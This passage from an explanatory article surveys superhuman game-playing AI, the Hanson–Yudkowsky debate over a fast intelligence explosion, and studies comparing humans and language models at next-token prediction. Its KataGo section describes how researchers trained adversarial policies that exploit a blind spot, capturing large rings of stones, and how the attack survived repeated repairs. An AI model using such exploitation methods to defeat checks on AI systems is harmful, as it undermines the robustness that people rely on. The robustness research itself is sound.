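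In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) overcame them with Ataraxos, a program that used no human games. Through self-play, a pair of networks learned to arrange the pieces and move them. Early in training, the algorithm made large changes to the program's strategy but heavily penalised extreme strategies. It reduced both the size of the changes and the penalty over time. This kept the program from endlessly switching to whatever beat its latest strategy. Another network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where the true pieces are on record. To choose a move, Ataraxos sampled likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, played out candidate moves under each and shifted its strategy towards the moves that did well.

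Its opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history. Over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15 of their 20 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. A version for Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

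These are superhuman results in the strict sense, and training the Stratego program cost only a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues also applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game for three players. Those programs set records among programs, but that doesn't show how they compare with the best human players.

### Real-time play and negotiation

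In StarCraft II, players build an economy and command an army in real time, and each sees only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from both human games and its own, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its agents first learned to imitate people, then trained in a league against a varied and changing set of strategies. Google DeepMind (2019) then entered AlphaStar on the game's official server, where it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players. It reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of players. Up to one ranked player in 500 may still have been better, so AlphaStar was very strong but not superhuman.

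Results from a simpler real-time game suggest that human data is not always necessary. In Generals.io, players expand across a grid, much of which they cannot see, and try to capture the enemy general. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The longer match is much stronger evidence, because a player of equal strength would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The agent also finished first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. Straka and Schmid write in an earlier version of the work that the agent used neither imitation of human players nor a league of opponents.

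Diplomacy is harder to learn through self-play alone. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and between moves they negotiate in ordinary language, making and breaking alliances. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which inferred other players' intentions from their messages, planned its moves and wrote messages to support the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is human-level play, and the comparison group was weaker than in the Stratego match because it included anyone who played in the league.

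Cicero relied heavily on human data. Its language model trained on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games, according to *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*. This was hard to avoid, because training a program to negotiate only with copies of itself gives it no incentive to use English or to learn what persuades human players.

### Beating KataGo with weak play

All these results describe how well a system does against opponents who are trying to play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tested KataGo against a program, called an adversary, that was trained only to beat it. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

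The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on the official scoring, which ended the game. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this. The researchers then repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

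This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a level of search at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but even with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but people can learn its attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

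### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of self-play games began from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after more training against the updated program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, KataGo and its adversary took turns training against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The other used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program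 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with repair | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more repair | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more repair | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
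| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each win rate is for an adversary trained against that program or a close relative. The repairs made attacks harder. A fresh adversary won 81% of games against the program from the arms race when the program used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well, but each new variation, such as a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it, could still succeed. A human would find all of these variations about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot safely recapture.

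The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether current versions have the same weakness. They do make it unlikely that the convolutional network was the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against an opponent with its own strength and tendencies may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

### Can a superhuman program lose to an amateur's trick?

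Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on who its opponents are and what they know. A professional who had never heard of the attack would lose to KataGo almost every time, while a much weaker player who had studied the attack could win under the same rules.

An average win rate can hide such a weakness. If a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents, and one opponent in a thousand knows an attack that beats it 97% of the time, its overall win rate is still about 99.8%. The attack on KataGo also violates the transitivity that Elo ratings assume, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

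A match is a better test when the opponent has time to search for weaknesses. Niemeijer had three weeks and a financial incentive, so the Stratego result is stronger evidence than a match against an unprepared champion would be. But 20 games allow far less searching than the more than 2,000 GPU-days used to train the Go adversary.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A program can beat people because it calculates more than they do or because it has learned something they don't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such knowledge in AlphaZero and teach it to chess grandmasters.

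The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. For each concept, they used an optimisation procedure to search for the simplest direction that distinguished AlphaZero's preferred lines of play from the alternatives. They then discarded concepts that did not help another AI system choose moves or that contained nothing beyond what they could find in human games, and selected chess positions that illustrated the rest.

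Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then got better at finding them. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to prepare to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed ideas about which principles apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines the same principles more freely.

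The experiment is evidence that some of AlphaZero's strength came from knowledge that even leading players lacked, and that people could understand this knowledge once they saw it. The evidence is limited because only four people took part and the experiment measured how often they agreed with AlphaZero. A grandmaster could get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without winning more games.

### What self-play needs

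Self-play needs a fast and accurate simulator, and Sokota and colleagues claim practical uses only for problems where people can build one. Their Stratego simulator processed millions of moves per second, and the one for Generals.io ran at over 40 million frames per second on a single GPU. Sokota and colleagues name financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as real settings with hidden information, but nobody can replay a negotiation a million times to see how a different offer would have turned out.

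It also needs a clear outcome that the program reaches often enough to learn from. Two programs that place stones at random in Go will still finish a game with a winner. Straka explains in *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* that an agent moving at random on a full-size Generals.io board almost never captures the enemy general, so it has hardly any wins to learn from. His first agent therefore began by imitating people, as AlphaStar had. The later agent skipped this step, but it used a simulator fast enough to produce vast numbers of games.

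Finally, the opponents must be of similar strength. A player that loses 999 games out of 1,000 learns little from the results, because it almost always loses whether its moves are good or bad. Self-play solves this, since a copy is always an equal opponent. But the adversary trained to beat KataGo started from random weights, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

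However, an equally strong opponent may not play a wide variety of strategies. If neither copy of KataGo ever tries to surround a large ring, neither learns to defend one. A league like AlphaStar's supplies more varied opponents but requires more computing. Tseng and colleagues consider methods of this kind a promising way to make Go programs more robust.

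## The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero shows about general AI

AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go in days, using a method people had written. Since 2017, people have disagreed over what this shows about AI that could do most intellectual work. The dispute continues an older one between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, over whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world by improving itself. Researchers still take that possibility seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

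### The debate of 2008 to 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchanges. "Foom" was their word for a fast, local rise in one system's abilities. Yudkowsky took "fast" to mean weeks or hours, although he said his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. "Local" meant that the gains would stay within one project. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Each improvement would then help the AI find the next.

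Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, by which he meant the general design of a mind, including how it learns, and not just the structure of a neural network. His main evidence was that humans had built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees had not, which he attributed largely to humans' better design. Human reasoning still has many visible flaws, so he saw no reason for the gains from better design to stop at the human level.

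Hanson thought humans had surpassed other animals mainly because language let them accumulate culture. He thought a capable mind needs a vast stock of knowledge and skills, which many people build up in small steps. He imagined a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's research team, which in 1968 introduced the public to the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools had not made the team radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that besides a few key insights, most tools need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

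Knowledge also leaks between competitors. If one team has thirty insights its rivals lack, and the rivals have thirty it lacks, its overall lead may be small. Hanson therefore expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, perhaps dramatically, without letting one project overtake everyone else. In 2011 he compared intelligence to the quality of a city like New York, which depends on thousands of little things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, which somebody can design and build.

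They also disagreed about how far self-improvement could go. Hanson estimated that an AI starting small would need to increase its capacity by more than twenty powers of ten, or over sixty doublings, to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought it would take some years to bring an AI to the critical point where it could improve itself strongly and sustainably. He thought it would then improve by two to six powers of ten before it could develop advanced nanotechnology. He placed the critical point at, or probably well before, the level of a slightly superhuman mind that could write its own textbooks on AI. So in 2008 he expected recursive self-improvement to begin before AI surpassed humans in general ability.

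Hanson thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and said that somebody should be working on that possibility. Before the 2011 debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards it favoured Hanson's by 33 to 32, and many more people were undecided.

### Yudkowsky's argument in 2017

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence for his side of that debate. The piece was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded as the Singularity Institute.

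He began with the program's simplicity. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of its predecessor's two, and he noted that it had no handcrafted features and no training on human games. If strong AI required many specialised parts, as he understood Hanson to believe, removing parts should have made the program weaker, but it became stronger. DeepMind's tests of the two designs support him on this point, but people chose the simpler design, so the tests don't show that an AI could find such designs itself.

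Yudkowsky's next premise was that AlphaGo Zero played better without any of the Go strategy people had developed over centuries. He read Hanson as arguing that this kind of accumulated knowledge would prevent AI from rapidly gaining abilities in many fields at once. However, AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge of Go because self-play was an easy substitute.

He also argued that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead without relying on a market of component suppliers. He thought competitors lacked Google's specialised chips, DeepMind's skill in using published ideas, or both. This premise has held up less well. Other groups soon repeated the result, and KataGo did so with far less computing, which is closer to Hanson's view that insights leak out.

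The last premise was that Go programs had improved quickly, going in about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. DeepMind achieved this by improving and simplifying the architecture. Yudkowsky concluded from this that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

That conclusion holds for Go. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training show how much a system can learn with a fixed method, and the two years of progress from one program to the next show how quickly people can improve the method. No AI improved the methods for building AI in either case. Whether the conclusion holds more widely depends on how much general intelligence resembles Go.

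Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. He answered that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. He wrote that the real world might contain facts so hard to learn that even a very fast AI could not absorb them quickly. If so, he argued, Hanson's side should state this as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. He had not predicted its success, and had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

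### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could grow relative to the rest of the world, across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that far outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms for ordering long lists and linear regression for making predictions from data. AlphaGo Zero added another such tool. But most software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the main difficulty. He doubted that any single new tool would remove the need for that complexity. He thought progress, averaged over all fields, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

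In the comments, Hanson argued that one success should change people's minds only a little, and he used terrorism as an analogy. A large attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every quiet day is slight evidence that they are becoming rarer. Even at a constant rate, a large attack will happen now and then. Similarly, if tools as powerful as AlphaGo Zero have always appeared occasionally, one more is about what we would expect at the old rate.

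Some readers found this too dismissive. One pointed out that DeepMind had improved the program by removing complicated details, which adding a tool to the collection would not explain. Another, who found Hanson more convincing overall, would change their mind if there were a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, which one Go program could not provide.

A commenter also distinguished a general learning method from a program that is itself general. DeepMind's method might work for many games, but as far as the commenter knew, a program that had learned Go could not go on to learn another game and still play both at a superhuman level. AlphaZero fits this description because it used a separate network for each game.

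### How unusual was the progress in Go?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does, argued in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky that Go programs could improve so quickly because people had previously invested very little in them. Large gains were still available when a well-funded laboratory took up the problem. In a competitive industry, companies would probably have found many of those gains already.

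Christiano compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend in Go programs, which had improved by about one "stone" a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is a unit of handicap in Go, which DeepMind treated as worth 230 Elo points. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, and one of those stones came from more computing during play. Christiano thought the best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that version. On these figures, beating them was not far ahead of the trend.

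AlphaGo Zero was harder to reconcile with this account. Christiano first estimated that it was about five years ahead of its nearest competition. He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. In DeepMind's ratings, the program was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and earlier programs had gained roughly 200 points a year. Go programs had therefore made 16 years' worth of progress in five years, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. When he allowed for better hardware during play and inflated self-play ratings, the lead fell to between seven and nine years, but his final best guess was ten, which he agreed was a lot more than his first estimate of five.

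Christiano's revision therefore weakens his claim that Yudkowsky had exaggerated the jump. Yudkowsky also suspected that someone had chosen in hindsight to measure progress in stones because that made it look smooth, but Christiano pointed out that his graph dated from 2014. Christiano's argument about investment depends on whether general AI will come from a neglected area, as superhuman Go did, or from one in which many companies are already competing, rather than on the exact size of the jump.

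The two also disagreed about how important technologies usually develop. Christiano thought inventions start out too crude to matter much and become important as investment grows, by which time progress is more predictable. Yudkowsky compared general AI to the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aircraft, where getting the technology to work at all was a large change. Christiano considered the bomb close to the most extreme plausible case, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars. But he agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way AlphaZero's playing strength had, progress would be extremely fast.

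In 2023, a LessWrong contributor writing as DragonGod argued that the success of self-play in Go, a narrow domain, does not show that it can produce general competence. Richer domains do not seem to allow the same kind of training, at least with the computing power likely to be available soon. Even unlimited computing power might not be enough, because people would still have to devise an objective that rewards general intelligence. For example, two copies of a program could compete to design a treatment for a disease, but the rules of the game could not determine which treatment cures patients.

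DragonGod also argued that deep learning should have made people less confident in a sudden explosion. Yudkowsky's original argument relied heavily on a seed AI that could rewrite its own code cheaply. But nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, and training a successor to a large network can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. If this makes recursive self-improvement harder, people who expected it to cause an explosion now have less reason to expect one. AlphaGo Zero gives them another reason to expect one only if general abilities can improve through something like self-play.

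### Was recursive self-improvement a conservative argument?

By 2021, Yudkowsky could imagine people scaling up a system to "interesting human+ levels" without recursive self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary. He had been surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems needed and how quickly they improved with more computing power. He thought AI might even stay at that level for a while, short of superintelligence, though he still expected an intelligence explosion later.

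This revision brought him closer to Hanson, who had never treated recursive self-improvement as necessary for AI to surpass humans and had expected capable AI to come mainly from knowledge and computing. The two still disagreed about how fast and how local later progress would be.

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) defended MIRI against the charge that it had spent too much time on the idea. Nate Soares recalled that when he joined the field in 2013 or 2014, many people still claimed that general AI was impossible or could not exceed humans by much. Recursive self-improvement was one answer to them, because a sufficiently capable AI could improve itself until it far surpassed humans. Soares called this a "super conservative argument" because AlphaZero later surpassed people by simpler means.

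The logic is sound, because showing that a difficult method can achieve a goal proves that the goal is achievable, even if someone later finds an easier method. But AlphaZero achieved superhuman play only in a few board games, so its results alone cannot confirm the claim about general AI.

A commenter objected that Soares had also misdescribed the history. The Singularity Institute had planned to build a seed AI and had said so on its website around 2006. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky joked that a better name for it would have been the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". His 2008 statements also support the commenter, because he predicted that strong self-improvement would occur by the time AI became slightly superhuman. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI could develop that way.

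Soares and Bensinger acknowledge part of this, writing that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning and that people at MIRI were slow to recognise how far deep learning might go. It may still be true that self-improvement could take AI beyond humans, but the forecast that it would have to come first now looks much weaker.

Christiano argued that improving AI is one job among many, so AI should surpass humans at it at about the same time as at other jobs. AI would surpass humans at a substantial share of tasks before then, so one should normally expect superhuman performance without recursive self-improvement.

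### What language models added

Language models gave the two sides evidence they could not get from Go, because a single model can write essays, translate and program. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong article, compared predictions from the old debate with later events and found slightly in Hanson's favour overall.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Article's verdict |
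|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Generally not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or computing? | Algorithms | Computing, along with knowledge | Hanson |
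| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less, with the right architecture | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |

Commenters disputed several of these verdicts. One sided with Yudkowsky on whether AI systems can pool their knowledge, because two separately trained language models cannot simply combine what they have learned, and averaging their weights works only if they shared the early part of their training. Whether improvements spread depends on the kind of improvement. A change to one model's weights is generally useless to another model, but a better training method can spread to many projects. Recursive self-improvement concerns methods, so the evidence on this question favours Hanson.

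The evidence on computing is stronger. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, however, the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, according to estimates cited in the comments. Better algorithms over the same period made training about 44 times more efficient on one image-recognition benchmark. Algorithms still mattered, because the extra computing would have achieved much less without suitable methods, and one commenter argued that researchers' time may often have been the real bottleneck. Even so, the growth in computing makes it look less likely that a small team in a basement could build such a mind.

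The role of human knowledge is harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero did without it, while GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large share of everything people have written. The article also cited DeepMind's StarCraft program, which had needed human games, as evidence for Hanson. That evidence is weaker now because later programs mastered Stratego and Generals.io without human games. Language models remain the better evidence for Hanson because they are far more general than any game-playing program.

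The evidence favours Yudkowsky most on the question of simplicity. He has said that GPT-3 generalised more widely, with a simpler architecture, than even he had argued to Hanson. The article found no clear prediction of this in their debate, so it earns Yudkowsky little credit as a forecaster. It is still important evidence about AI, because GPT-3 kept almost the same architecture as GPT-2 and became much more capable, largely through more training. The reader of Hanson's 2017 reply had asked for this kind of record, although it covers only a few years, and many small engineering improvements also contributed to later models.

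Language models therefore support both Yudkowsky's claim that simple designs can produce broad abilities and Hanson's claim that those abilities require huge amounts of knowledge and computing. They also make AlphaGo Zero less important to the argument about recursive self-improvement, because they are broad systems that improved through methods people chose. But AlphaGo Zero learned by winning games, and learning to predict human writing gives a model no comparable pressure to surpass the writers. The 2023 article also appeared before AI companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable problems, which lets a language model learn from its own successful attempts, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did.

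## Humans and language models compared at predicting the next token

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Researchers have compared people with base models at this task, and even small models from around 2020 did better. People wrote the text these models learn from, but predicting text is a different skill from writing it. An author needs to find one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to assign sensible probabilities to all the ways that thousands of different authors might continue theirs.

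### Cross-entropy and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The simplest way to score a model's predictions is top-1 accuracy, the share of positions at which the token with the highest probability is the one that comes next. This ignores all the other probabilities, so a model that gives the correct token 49% and a wrong one 51% scores no better than a model that gives the correct token almost nothing.

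Training instead uses cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. The cross-entropy *L* is the average loss over a text of *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a model makes three predictions and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average loss, *L*, is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2^*L*, which here is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Giving a correct token a very low probability raises perplexity sharply. If the third probability had been 1/1,024, the loss on that token would have been 10 bits and the perplexity about 20.

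Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of writing.

### Guessing the most likely token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first experiment, an online game, players saw the beginning of a passage, typed the token they thought most likely to come next, saw the correct token, and then guessed the one after it. The 60 players made 18,530 guesses in total. They were staff or advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour.

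The players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, was more accurate than every player. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy ranged from 26% to 32%.

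The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had memorised some of the test pages during training. To check this, Shlegeris and colleagues tested several models on text from their training data and on text held back from it. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, was right 57.9% of the time on the training text and 58.0% on the held-back text, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

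Tokens are a more serious problem for the comparison, because people don't normally think in them. A model's vocabulary might divide "wasp" into "was" and "p", and a token often includes the space before a word. The players had not studied the vocabulary, though the website helped them by rejecting anything that was not a token. The researchers also excluded the 6.3% of questions whose answers players could not type, such as line breaks.

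When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. Unfamiliar tokens may therefore explain much of the original gap, but the narrowing could have other causes. People may be more inclined to guess whole words, and excluding word fragments also removes many rare names, which the models' wide knowledge especially helps them predict.

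### Estimating human perplexity

Language models are trained to give a probability to every possible next token, which top-1 accuracy does not measure. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities for each position in a text, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. In a second game, 54 people read the beginning of a web page and saw two candidate tokens. One was the real next token, and the other came from GPT-2 small (117 million weights). Players said how likely each candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 answers between 1% and 99%. The estimate used 1,640 of these judgements.

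Each judgement gives a ratio. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that a person assigns to a token *x*, and let *y* be the correct token. A person who thinks *x* is 75% likely to be the real one is treating it as three times as likely as *y*, so *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*) is 3. Because all the probabilities add up to 1, these ratios are enough to recover the probability of the correct token:

*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*)],

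where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, including *y*. Suppose there are only three tokens and a person gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third is correct, the ratios are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. They add up to 5, so the person gave the correct token a probability of 1/5, or 0.2.

With a real vocabulary, this would require tens of thousands of questions for every position. Importance sampling reduces that to a few. The researchers drew tokens at random from GPT-2 small, which selects likely tokens more often, and divided each token's ratio by the probability GPT-2 small gave it to correct for the uneven selection. The average of the results estimates the full sum. If GPT-2 small gave the three tokens in the example probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the corrected ratios would be 5, 6 and 4. Their average, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly the full sum of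 5, and because all three are close to 5, even a small sample gives a reasonable estimate.

Players knew that one candidate came from a language model, which could distort their answers. Suppose a player thinks "dog" is three times as likely as "cat" to come next, but also expects GPT-2 small to produce "dog" three times as often. These beliefs cancel out, so the player's best guess is that each candidate has a 50% chance of being the real one. The researchers wanted to measure the first belief, so they weighted the rewards by GPT-2 small's probabilities. A player seeking the highest score should then answer 75% for "dog".

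People's estimated perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's, even when the researchers used only the 84 of 120 questions in which the correct token was a word. But the estimate depends on calibration as well as knowledge of language. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people give match how often they are right. If someone is right 90% of the time and always says 90%, their average loss is about 0.47 bits per question. If they always say 99%, it rises to about 0.68 bits, even though they are right just as often. Shlegeris and colleagues think poor calibration probably accounts for part of the high human perplexity, and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

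The coarse answers may also have hurt the players, who could not say 97% or 0.1%. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also tested models with their probabilities rounded to the nearest of the same 11 answers. On the other hand, their method tends to underestimate perplexity with few samples. In tests on language models whose true loss they knew, the error was at most about half a bit, much smaller than the difference between people and models. The method also assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities for a given passage, which is a simplification.

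The second experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but it doesn't give a reliable figure. The first experiment is easier to interpret because players only had to name one token, so their calibration didn't matter.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a similar game to study how predictable English is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked people to guess a text letter by letter, counting the space as a 27th letter. In one test, the person kept guessing until they found the right letter, and their first guess was right for 79 of 102 letters. In another, where the 100 preceding letters were known, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

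This is consistent with the 29% that people scored on tokens. Letters are easier to guess because there are only 27 options, and the first few letters of a word often determine the rest. Someone with an independent 80% chance of guessing each letter would get five in a row right only about a third of the time.

Shannon used the guesses to estimate entropy, the average amount of information in each letter. He imagined that the guesser had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of guesses each letter took, such as one, one and five for the first three letters, the twin could reconstruct the text. The list of numbers therefore contains all the information in the text. Most of the numbers are ones, so the list takes few bits to record, and this gives an upper limit on the entropy. Shannon calculated a lower limit separately and put the entropy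 of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the guesser knew the previous 100 letters.

If a token averages 4.5 characters, these limits correspond to a perplexity of roughly 6.5 to 58 per token. On held-out text of a different kind, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 and GPT-J about 12. Both fall within the human range, which is too wide to show whether people or models predict better. Shannon was also using people's guesses to estimate how well an ideal predictor could predict English. He warned that his samples were small and that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were usually harder to guess than ordinary literary English.

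Shannon's game needs only the order of a person's guesses, whereas Shlegeris and colleagues' second game needs their probabilities. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, got probabilities by having people bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1. Spreading the money evenly over all 27 symbols leaves the total unchanged, which corresponds to about 4.75 bits per letter, while always betting everything on the right letter multiplies it by 27 each time, which corresponds to zero bits. A gambler who knows English well but is overconfident loses money, so this method also measures calibration.

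### A podcast and a crowd of guessers

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which people predicted whole words from the transcript of a 30-minute podcast, about 5,000 words long. The researchers divided the transcript into six parts and assigned 50 people to each. Participants saw up to ten preceding words, typed a guess for the next one, saw the answer and continued.

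The average participant was right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for someone who always guessed "the". The researchers also compared the most common of the 50 answers with GPT-2's top prediction. Both were right on 27.6% of the words, only the crowd on 9.2%, only GPT-2 on 8.4%, and neither on 54.7%. In total, the crowd was right on about 37% of the words and GPT-2 on about 36%.

GPT-2 was better than an average person but no better than 50 people together. One person's mistaken guess does little harm when the other 49 disagree with it, so a group's pooled answers can be much more accurate than a typical member's. Shlegeris and colleagues describe the 28% as the score of an "ensemble" of 50 people, but it is the average individual score. The experiment still supports their conclusion about individuals. The ten-word limit may also have put people at a disadvantage, although five of the six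 groups had listened to the earlier parts of the story before they began.

### The claim that human perplexity is 12

Before these comparisons, some people believed that humans were still better than language models at predicting the next token. In a 2020 presentation, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure came from a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, and Shlegeris and colleagues explain why they reject it.

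The 2017 study estimated human perplexity from ratings of sentences, without having anyone predict words. Participants rated each sentence from 0, for clearly not written by a human, to 3, for clearly human. For each source of sentences, the researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They then fitted a curve relating this score to the perplexity of several language models, the best of which was small even for the time, and extended it far beyond those models. The curve reached the score of human writing at a perplexity of 12.

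This is an estimate of how well a language model would have to predict before its sentences seemed human, assuming the curve continued the same way. It does not measure how well people predict. The human and GPT-3 figures also came from different collections of text, although Shlegeris and colleagues consider this a minor problem.

### The models' advantage in training data

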